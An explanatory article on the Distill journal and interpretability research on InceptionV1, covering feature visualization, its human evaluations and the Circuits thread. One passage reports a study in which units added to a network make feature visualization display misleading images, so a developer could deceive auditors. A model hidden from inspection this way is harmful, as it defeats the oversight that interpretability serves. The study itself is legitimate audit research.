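# Distill: the interactive machine learning journal and its influence on interpretability research

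## What was Distill, and how did it differ from other journals?

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed journal of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Its articles were web pages, and many contained interactive diagrams in which a reader could, for example, drag a slider to change a curve. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google's AI research group, Google Brain, put the first articles online in 2016 and formally launched the journal on 20 March 2017. Volunteer editors ran it until July 2021, when they announced a hiatus (Distill, 2021) that has since become indefinite. The journal was small, and it matters to the history of AI research mainly because Olah and a changing group of colleagues used it to publish their attempts to work out what the individual parts of an image-recognition program do.

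Distill's founders thought researchers got too little academic credit for interactive explanations. In *Distill*, their announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none for such work. Conventional venues published PDFs, which cannot hold a working diagram, so many researchers had to write what the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, calls a "proxy paper", a conventional article whose main purpose is to earn credit for the unconventional work. Olah had faced this problem directly. In a launch-day post on the colah blog, Olah (2017) gave up writing deep learning articles there to co-edit Distill. Readers had opened those articles more than two million times, and some university courses used them as standard references.

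Two days later, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) offered a theory behind the complaint. Programmers take on technical debt when they write code quickly and leave the cleanup for later. Research debt is the explaining and tidying that researchers have left undone. In a group of N researchers, each person explains their own ideas once but has to understand everyone else's, so each person's effort grows roughly as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b the effort of understanding one colleague. Putting more effort into explaining lowers b, which is multiplied by N. Saving one second for each of a blog post's 100,000 readers saves nearly 30 hours in total. When b stays high, researchers specialise to limit how much they have to understand, and the field fragments.

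Olah and Carter thought that reducing research debt took more than better prose. Often the ideas are still rough, and a good explanation needs a new notation, picture or way of dividing up the problem, which can take as much insight as the original discovery. They called this work distillation. Some people gain from making their work look difficult, but Olah and Carter thought the larger reason so few researchers did distillation was that it offered no career path and no role models. They based this on their experience of colleagues, not on a survey.

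### Who backed the launch

Google Brain employed both founders. Carter and Olah named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as collaborators. The publicly described support was mostly committee members and prize money. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI joined the steering committee, and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped pay for a prize, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Distill* (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017). In DeepMind's post, also titled *Distill*, Mohamed and King (2017) wrote that DeepMind was sponsoring the prize and that Shakir Mohamed would sit on the committee. Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at YC Research, was another committee member. In a post for Y Combinator, again titled *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) expressed the most ambitious hopes, that readers would one day change the models inside an article, test hypotheses there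 and do new research without leaving the page.

The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning was legally separate from the journal and open to work published anywhere. According to Distill's prize page, the prize would make annual awards of about $10,000 each from a $125,000 endowment funded by Olah, Brockman, the Google engineer Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records that the organisation contributed $25,000 and agreed to administer the prize. Open Philanthropy already had a programme on risks from advanced AI. Its staff thought clear explanation might make machine learning systems easier to interpret, and so safer, but said this was not a major factor in the decision.

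Carter and Olah's announcement also described Distill as "an independent organization". Critics would come back to that phrase.

### From draft to published article

The editors took their methods from software development. An author built the article as a web page and kept it in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code with a record of every change. According to Distill's submission guide, the author could keep the repository private, share it with the reviewers and email the editors to begin. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether the article suited the journal, then brought in outside reviewers, who took one to three months. They judged the article's scientific integrity, including its openness about weaknesses, whether it advanced the field's discussion, and the quality of its writing and design. An article with a sound result could fail because it explained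 the result poorly.

Distill's reviews took place in the issue tracker of each article's repository, the page where programmers normally log bugs. When an article was published, its repository and reviews became public. In the early years, editors also worked on the diagrams and prose themselves, spending tens of hours on each article. They stopped promising this help in 2018.

Like other journal papers, each Distill article had a DOI (a permanent identifier for citation) and an entry in Google Scholar. A Creative Commons licence let anyone reuse its text and figures with credit. Several articles linked their diagrams to notebooks, pages of code that reproduce a figure in the browser and let the reader change it. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed these articles.

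Review continued after publication. Any reader could open an issue or propose an edit, and if an author left a serious objection unanswered, moderators could display it in the article's margin. The editors strictly enforced the traditional rule against publishing work that was substantially the same as something already published elsewhere. They feared that people would otherwise mistake a Distill article for a blog post accompanying the real paper.

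### What a slider adds: the momentum article

In their progress report of August 2018, the Distill editors (2018), in *Distill Update 2018*, held up one article as the best example of what they wanted: Goh (2017), *Why Momentum Really Works*. Gabriel Goh's subject was a standard method for training models. Training means searching for the settings w that make an error f(w) as small as possible. The simplest method, gradient descent, takes repeated steps downhill: wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ), where ∇f is the slope and α, the step-size, fixes how far to go. Momentum adds a memory of earlier steps:

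zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

With β = 0 this is plain gradient descent. With β close to 1, past steps count for a lot.

The usual explanation of momentum is a heavy ball rolling down a hill. Goh thought this was true but explained too little, and worked through a case that can be solved exactly, a bowl-shaped quadratic function. For this function, the error splits into independent components, one per direction of the bowl, each with its own curvature λ. One step of gradient descent multiplies a component by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. The error shrinks quickly in steep directions and barely changes in flat ones, but it grows in any direction where αλ is above 2.

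One diagram shows three components, with λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, above a slider for α. As the reader increases α, the flattest component converges faster, until the steepest overshoots so much that it becomes just as slow. The best compromise is α ≈ 1.98, where both keep about 98% of their error at each step. Another diagram adds a slider for β. With the best α and β, the share of error kept at each step falls to about 82% in the long run, because the speed now depends on the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature (the ratio is 100 here) rather than the ratio itself.

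A printed paper could include all of these formulas, but it would have more trouble showing what happens between the cases they describe. With two sliders, a reader can find where the method diverges, or see the ripples that momentum produces, without calculating anything. The editors reported that Goh also benefited, because building the diagrams exposed gaps in the author's own understanding. They gave no test of whether readers learn more this way, so the case for it rests on their judgement and on what readers can see by trying the diagrams.

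In the acknowledgments, Goh describes the editing in unusual detail. Carter redesigned many of the diagrams, and Olah commented on everything from the structure to the alignment of equations. An anonymous reviewer caught two errors that Goh called non-trivial. After publication, one reader found an off-by-one mistake in an equation, and another copy-edited the whole piece.

### Discussions and threads

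In August 2019 the editors tried something different and published a debate about a paper by other researchers, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT had released that May. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that has been altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations exploit patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the right label, whereas many researchers regarded adversarial examples as the result of a defect that better models would not have. In their central experiment they altered pictures of, say, dogs until a classifier took them for cats, labelled them "cat", and trained a new classifier only on such apparently mislabelled images. The new classifier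 still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats.

Olah and Ludwig Schubert, another editor, collected six invited comments and the original team's replies. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reproduced the central experiment independently, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Commenters also found limits to the experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the altered images contained faint versions of ordinary, visible cues. Such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the new classifier's 88% accuracy when the wrong labels were random, but Goh found no sign that it mattered when they followed a fixed rule. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial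 examples that taught a new classifier nothing about real images, so at least some adversarial examples are simply bugs.

The MIT team agreed, writing in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never meant to rule bugs out and would amend their paper to make that clear. Some commenters had spent weeks on the exercise, far longer than most referees spend on a review. But this was a favourable case, because the paper was famous and disputed, and the team had released its code, models and data.

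The other new format was the thread, a looser collection of short articles and critical comments on one narrow topic, which grew over time and had a public chat channel. The editors began the first thread, on circuits inside neural networks, in March 2020 and later added another on self-organising systems. Distill's introduction to the Circuits thread describes its contents as early, exploratory research. Earlier contributors to the thread decided what to admit, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This process was less strict than the journal's normal peer review, so publication in Distill is weaker evidence of quality for a Circuits article than for a normally reviewed one.

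### Readers and critics

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers. The editors counted over a million unique readers, more than 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes so few papers can accept only strong ones. Output stayed low to the end, and Distill's full index has 30 entries, excluding two editorials and counting each thread once.

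Distill's prize drew 59 entries, including lecture series many hours long, and the judges had no procedure for comparing those with articles. In August 2018 the editors apologised for not having made an award and set a new deadline of Thanksgiving. Nobody seems ever to have won, as the prize page lists no winner and there is no trace of a public announcement.

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, had already noticed the missing prize. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, posted in June 2018 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he disputed that Distill was independent. Google owned the web domain, Anderson could find no record of Distill as a legal entity, and the editors did not answer emails. He counted 21 Google employees and 12 editors among 26 authors. The figure for editors is misleading because it counts bylines rather than people: Olah appears six times,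 Carter five, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after publishing in the journal, once. Anderson's complaint still holds, however, because Olah or Carter had co-written seven of the ten pieces published by then. He was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal" and advised the editors to move it out of Google and appoint an editorial board.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen mostly represents the views of publishing companies. Downes wrote that researchers already took Distill seriously, so the other journals needed to change. Downes may well be right about Distill's standing, but that doesn't show the journal was independent. The editors addressed independence more directly in their August update, where they acknowledged frequent conflicts of interest and described handing such papers to an outside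 "acting editor". This protects decisions on individual papers but doesn't settle who owned the journal.

### Neural networks and InceptionV1

Seven of Distill's first ten articles had an editor among the authors, and two of those seven, from 2017 and 2018, were about the internal workings of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers, and each layer is made of neurons, also called units. A neuron outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies activations in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, by gradient descent or a related method, until the final layer gives good answers. In a network for images, the first layer receives pixels, and each neuron is a small pattern-detector that the network applies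 at every position in the picture. The network studied most in Distill's articles was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has around 10,000 neurons. Its designers chose the layout of the layers, but training set the weights, and nobody can tell at a glance from the weights what a neuron responds to. Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a trained network compute and how they lead from an input to an answer.

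## How does feature visualization work, and how well does it explain a neuron?

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most, but each photograph contains many things. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, it may be responding to the dogs, their fur or the grass. Feature visualization is an attempt to avoid this ambiguity by building an image from scratch that activates the neuron strongly and, ideally, contains little besides what the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explained how to do this well for InceptionV1 and was published with images for every channel of the network, along with the code.

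### Searching for an image

Where training adjusts a network's weights, feature visualization keeps them fixed and adjusts the image. If a(x) is the activation that an image x produces in the chosen neuron, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x),

the image with the highest activation. Nobody can solve this directly, so the search begins with random noise and climbs in small steps:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

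For each pixel, the derivative gives how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this procedure can only be expected to find a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

The researcher chooses what a(x) measures. It can be a neuron's activation at one position in the image, or its activation over all positions, which is the "channel objective" behind most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. Maximizing the sum of a whole layer's squared activations produces an image that exaggerates whatever the layer detects. For an entire class, such as "dog", a(x) can be either the logit, which is the network's raw score for the class, or the probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes. Logits gave better pictures.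 The usual explanation is that a search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the other scores, without adding anything dog-like, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought that probabilities might just be harder to optimize.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal had introduced the basic idea in 2009, and Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka applied a version of it at Google in 2015. Olah and Satyanarayan recalled in a 2018 Google blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, that these early attempts produced psychedelic images and that the code, released as DeepDream, started a small art movement.

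### Why the plain method produces noise

Without further constraints, the search mostly produces images full of high-frequency patterns, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, which look meaningless to a person but activate the neuron strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not fully explain them, but part of the cause is how these networks shrink an image between layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. When the derivative passes back through such a step, some pixels receive a larger share of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

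Much of the research between 2009 and 2017 went into suppressing this noise. One approach is to penalise high frequencies, either by subtracting a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step, but this also discourages genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. *Feature Visualization* used mild settings, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in scale of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

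A stronger remedy is a learned prior, which restricts the search to images that a second model, trained on real pictures, rates as plausible or can generate. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the second model. Every remedy involves some version of this trade-off. Weak constraints produce noise, while very strong ones produce something close to ordinary photographs, which contain misleading correlations.

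The main technical advance in *Feature Visualization* (2017) was probably a change of coordinates. Its search adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to an image (the Fourier basis) instead of the pixels. These waves range from broad, gradual changes to fine detail. In photographs the broad waves carry most of the energy, so the search first rescales the waves to give all frequencies equal energy. It also separates the colours, which tend to vary together in photographs.

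The image is x = Tz, where z holds the new coordinates and T converts them into pixels. A step of gradient ascent on z moves the image by η TTᵀ ∂a/∂x, whereas the plain method moves it by η ∂a/∂x. The factor TTᵀ enlarges broad changes and shrinks fine ones, so the search takes a different path. But because T is invertible, the new step is zero exactly where the old one was, and the same images are local maxima. Optimization researchers call this technique preconditioning.

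Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their preconditioner only sped up the search or also steered it to a different local maximum with a better image. Without preconditioning, the images kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of steps, which suggests that the plain method was only slow. Yet with all the other remedies switched off, preconditioning seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns by itself.

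### Making several images at once

A single image shows only one way to activate a neuron. For example, the image for unit 143 of layer mixed4a in InceptionV1 contains eyes and downward-curving edges, and anyone who saw only this image would probably conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads.

To check such guesses, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images together and added a term that rewards them for differing. For each image they computed a Gram matrix G, a device from research on imitating artistic styles:

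Gᵢⱼ = Σ layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

An entry is large when channels i and j are active in the same places. Because of the sum over positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together and discards where in the image they are. The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b, each written out as one long vector:

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ)·vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

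Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Because of the minus sign, similar images lower C, and the search is for images that raise both C and the activation.

For unit 143, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they still shared the texture of fur. This suggested that the neuron responds to that texture. Photographs that activate the neuron broadly confirmed the hypothesis, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. However, pushing the images to differ can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

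### What Distill built on the method

In the Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) labeled neurons with their feature visualizations instead of index numbers. A reader can choose a position in a photograph of a labrador and see visualizations of the neurons most active there, such as a floppy ear, a snout or some fur. The team also used attribution to estimate a neuron's effect on a class, multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so a reader can trace the floppy ear back to the simpler patterns that contributed to it. One photograph produces tens of thousands of activations, too many to inspect, so the team grouped neurons that were active together, but had to recompute the groups for every photograph. They also questioned whether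 a neuron keeps the same meaning across images and whether existing attribution methods can be trusted.

A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) produced an overview of a whole layer in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded all of a layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these million lists of activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made an image for each average. The result looks like a map, with regions for animal heads, water, text and fruit.

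The atlas also showed that one cell supporting "great white shark" looked like the red stitching of a baseball. Carter and colleagues predicted that pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale would change the network's answer to great white shark, and it did. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each and got the intended wrong answer about two times in five. Patches designed by an optimizer work far more reliably, but people devised these by reasoning about pictures of the network's interior, so their success is better evidence of understanding than how the pictures look. Carter and colleagues warned that many comparisons between classes reveal no such weakness.

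In March 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which applied feature visualization to CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on images paired with text. Some of its neurons respond to the same subject in several forms. One is active for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider".

### Do the images help people predict a neuron?

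Researchers publishing in Distill had judged their visualizations mostly by eye. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from them. Participants saw reference images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With synthetic references made by the Distill method, participants were right 82% of the time. With photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster on average.

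The experiments were small, with 10 participants in one and 23 in the other, but the result held for experts and lay people, and for hand-picked and random channels. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, the scores fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The comparison may favour photographs a little, because matching one photograph to another is easier than matching it to an optimized image. The design is still reasonable, since people mostly want to know how a network handles ordinary pictures.

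A defender of feature visualization could reply that its real advantage is separating what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. The same group tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different spot. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If the synthetic images isolate what the neuron responds to, people who have seen them should know which patch hides it.

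Synthetic images helped only slightly. Participants who saw them chose correctly 68% of the time (67% in the body of the paper), against 60% for people who saw no reference images. Photographs and mixtures of photographs and synthetic images worked about as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63%. Carelessness among the 323 online participants doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Accuracy varied a great deal between neurons, and a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a feature, so the experiment doesn't rule out causal insight in particular cases. But it is strong evidence against the general claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do.

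Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that none of the later networks they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and that photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images. They repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine models, and 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed their quality checks. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from about a million images to 400 million.

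Their most worrying result came from using photographs with slightly less extreme activations. At first, the two photographs were those with the highest and lowest activations in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the researchers then drew them from levels starting at the 99th percentile, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. So a visualization may show what activates a neuron most strongly and still give people little idea of how it behaves otherwise.

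These scores now need some correction. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs of middling activation, which should have given participants almost no information. Participants still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by using the weakly activating references to eliminate the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, the two models swap places in the 2023 ranking. This weakens any close comparison between models, including those with InceptionV1, which has no such baseline. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is much less affected, because Borowski and colleagues' one-image condition had no weakly activating references and participants still did better with photographs.

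### Can the images mislead?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested feature visualization by altering the network. They began by adding a few units to InceptionV1 that distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during a search. On photographs, a modified unit responded to feathers as before. During feature visualization, the added units switched it to a different signal, and the search produced an image of a doughnut. They could even make it produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, so a dishonest developer could in principle deceive an auditor who relied on these images.

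Ordinary networks contain no such trick, so the team also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualization for each output class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by real photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations were about as dissimilar as those caused by photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers because the visualizations don't look like photographs, but it is harder to excuse in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. However, the check covered only output classes, not the hidden neurons that Distill's authors mostly studied.

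Even a perfect visualization can leave a function's behavior on most inputs unknown. Suppose a function takes values between 0 and 1, and we know exactly which inputs give its maximum and minimum. It might be close to 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike at the maximum, or close to 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip at the minimum. These two functions have identical visualizations, but their values differ by almost 1 on nearly every input. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a function's output from its visualizations can guarantee a better result than always guessing halfway between the extremes.

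This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but trained neurons may well behave more smoothly than the worst case, and the 82% in the first experiment shows that people do learn something from the images. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, together with photographs and other methods, but advise against using it to confirm a conclusion.

 

Experiments in the four studies support the claim that a neuron in InceptionV1 often responds to something recognisable, at least for strong activations. People who had seen a few photographs could predict the response 92% of the time. The evidence is mostly against the separate claim that an optimized image is the best guide to what the neuron responds to.

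### Newer versions of the method

Researchers have kept working on the images, partly because the 2017 method works poorly on newer networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used it to make class images for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the network assigned only 21% of them to the intended class. CLIP, used as an independent check, identified 7%. VITAL's own method searches for an image whose activations across several layers match the statistical distribution of those from real reference photographs, rather than one that maximizes activation. It gives more weight to the activations that matter to the chosen neuron. CLIP identified 67% of the resulting images, compared with 69% of real photographs.

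In a study, 58 people also found VITAL's images easier to understand than those of rival methods. But the rival images were synthetic too, so the study didn't show whether VITAL's images are easier to understand than plain photographs. VITAL also takes its reference statistics from photographs, which brings back some of the risk of misleading correlations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes another alternative to hand-designed constraints, because such constraints may introduce their own biases.

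Other groups have changed what they visualize. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) generated images to maximize the predicted response of small regions of the human visual cortex in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large set.

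Colin and colleagues also used such features in their main experiment, on six recent vision models. The 377 participants saw a synthetic image of each feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps showing where in the photographs it activates. They then had to click on the feature in a new photograph or describe it in words. Features from the large general-purpose models were harder to locate and describe than those from an older-style classifier of the same size. Because every participant saw all three aids together, the experiment cannot show how much the synthetic image contributed.

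## What did the Circuits thread claim, and which claims have held up?

Feature visualization gives a picture of what activates a neuron, but it leaves open how the network computes the activation. To find that out, a researcher has to look at the weights. In March 2020 Olah, by then at OpenAI, and several colleagues began the Circuits thread to do this for InceptionV1, starting from individual neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the opening essay, made three claims about neural networks:

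1. Features are the basic units of a network, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, trained for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the layer's activations are x₁, …, xₙ, the direction v = (v₁, …, vₙ) gives the number v·x = v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one weight equal to 1 and the others 0.

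Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong. Their claim about features was already in dispute because many researchers suspected that image networks respond mainly to texture, or to patterns that people cannot see.

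### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The team chose curve detectors as the main test case because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or cars, which many people doubted. Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

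Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' behaviour. Feature visualization produces curves. Photographs that strongly activate a detector contain curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves also activate it, but straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly. When someone gradually rotates a photograph, one detector becomes inactive as the next becomes active. The other three lines of evidence concern the weights. The weights leading into a detector amount to a method for finding curves. The later neurons that use its output respond to curved shapes such as circles and spirals. A person who understands the method can also set the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

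The team examined one detector, unit 379 of mixed3b (written 3b:379), more closely than the rest. They checked its whole range of activations because a neuron's strongest responses can be a poor guide to its weaker ones. Its activation is above zero in only 11% of cases, and is usually weak even then. Nick Cammarata took more than 800 images from across the range and, without seeing the activations, sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at the wrong angle. The groups had clearly different activations.

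There was an awkward result, though. Strong activations are so rare that most of the stimuli classified as curves seemed to be ones that barely activated the neuron or did not activate it at all. The team put this down partly to labelling errors and to how rare clear curves are. They preferred a measure that gives more weight to strong responses. A neuron's average activation is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a),

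where p(a) is how often the activation a occurs, so a · p(a) is the contribution of that level to the average. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total for 3b:379. Many of the other images turned out to contain faint curves when the team looked at which parts of them had activated the neuron, so the true share is probably higher. Still, 55% is a modest figure for such a carefully chosen example, and it rests on the labels of one of the researchers.

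Drawings gave cleaner evidence that the detectors respond to curves. A simple drawn curve at the right angle could push a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. But the detectors are fragile, because barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

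### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

A curve detector in mixed3b takes its input from a 5 × 5 window of positions in the layer before. Its activation at position (x, y) is roughly

a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σᵢ Σ Wᵢ[p, q] · aᵢ(x + p, y + q)),

where i runs over the earlier neurons, p and q run over the window, and b is a constant. So for each earlier neuron there is a small grid of 25 weights, which a person can look at as a picture. (The grids in *Zoom In* merge two steps of the real network and ignore a simple function between them.)

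Some of the earlier neurons are cruder curve detectors. When a crude detector and a full one prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. A short piece of curve tangent to the arc at any point therefore raises the full detector's activation. When the crude detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the activation. The grids rotate with the orientation of the full detector, so understanding one of the ten detectors is most of what is needed to understand the others.

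In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by writing a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network without copying them from InceptionV1. The network had hundreds of neurons in five layers and around 50,000 parameters, and it combined edges into lines, lines into crude curves, and crude curves into full curve detectors. Over a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones do. This is probably the thread's best evidence, because choosing the weights required a precise account of how curve detection works. However, the handmade network performed poorly with colours and textures that the original can handle, and many of the original's smaller weights remain unexplained.

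In InceptionV1, a circuit for detecting dog heads spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this structure, because a network could also detect a dog from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing it. In one test, the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network misclassified animals that faced right. They planned a full article on the circuit, but none of the nine articles in Distill's list for the thread is devoted to it. The detailed evidence for circuits is therefore mostly about the early layers.

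### Neurons with several meanings

Reading a circuit this way requires knowing what the neurons at both ends of a weight respond to, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The three share no hidden property, since feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

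A car detector in layer mixed4c suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top, and to nothing else that the team could find. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of using another dedicated car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing cannot be due to difficulty in telling them apart. The team named this mixing superposition.

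Their explanation was that superposition saves neurons. Suppose a layer represents cars by the direction u and dogs by the direction v, both of length 1, and that a picture contains an amount c of car and d of dog. The activations are x = cu + dv, and reading off the dog feature gives

v·x = d + c(u·v).

The second term is an error, which is zero if the directions are perpendicular. A layer with n neurons can have only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, the network can tolerate a small error in order to represent many more features.

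Superposition was a serious problem for the project. It is compatible with the claim that features are directions, but it means that neurons don't correspond one-to-one with features, and in 2020 the team had no reliable way to find the right directions. They suggested either "unfolding" a trained network into one with pure features or training networks that have no polysemantic neurons. Other researchers have since tried both.

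### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors leave gaps, as there are some orientations that none of them prefers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing ones with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is for the input. There are more features than neurons, eight times as many for mixed3b. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for the total activity of its features, so it learns to describe each input with only a few of them. If the network really does store many seldom-used features in superposition, these directions should be close to the real ones.

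Gorton found features that closely match the known curve detectors, and others that fill several of the gaps. The autoencoder also split up unit 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. Its main components were one feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on activity, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a flaw in the autoencoder and that the neuron mixes two features. Gorton presented these results as examples, not as a systematic survey. They still support the more careful form of the 2020 claim, that the understandable units are directions, which only sometimes line up with single neurons.

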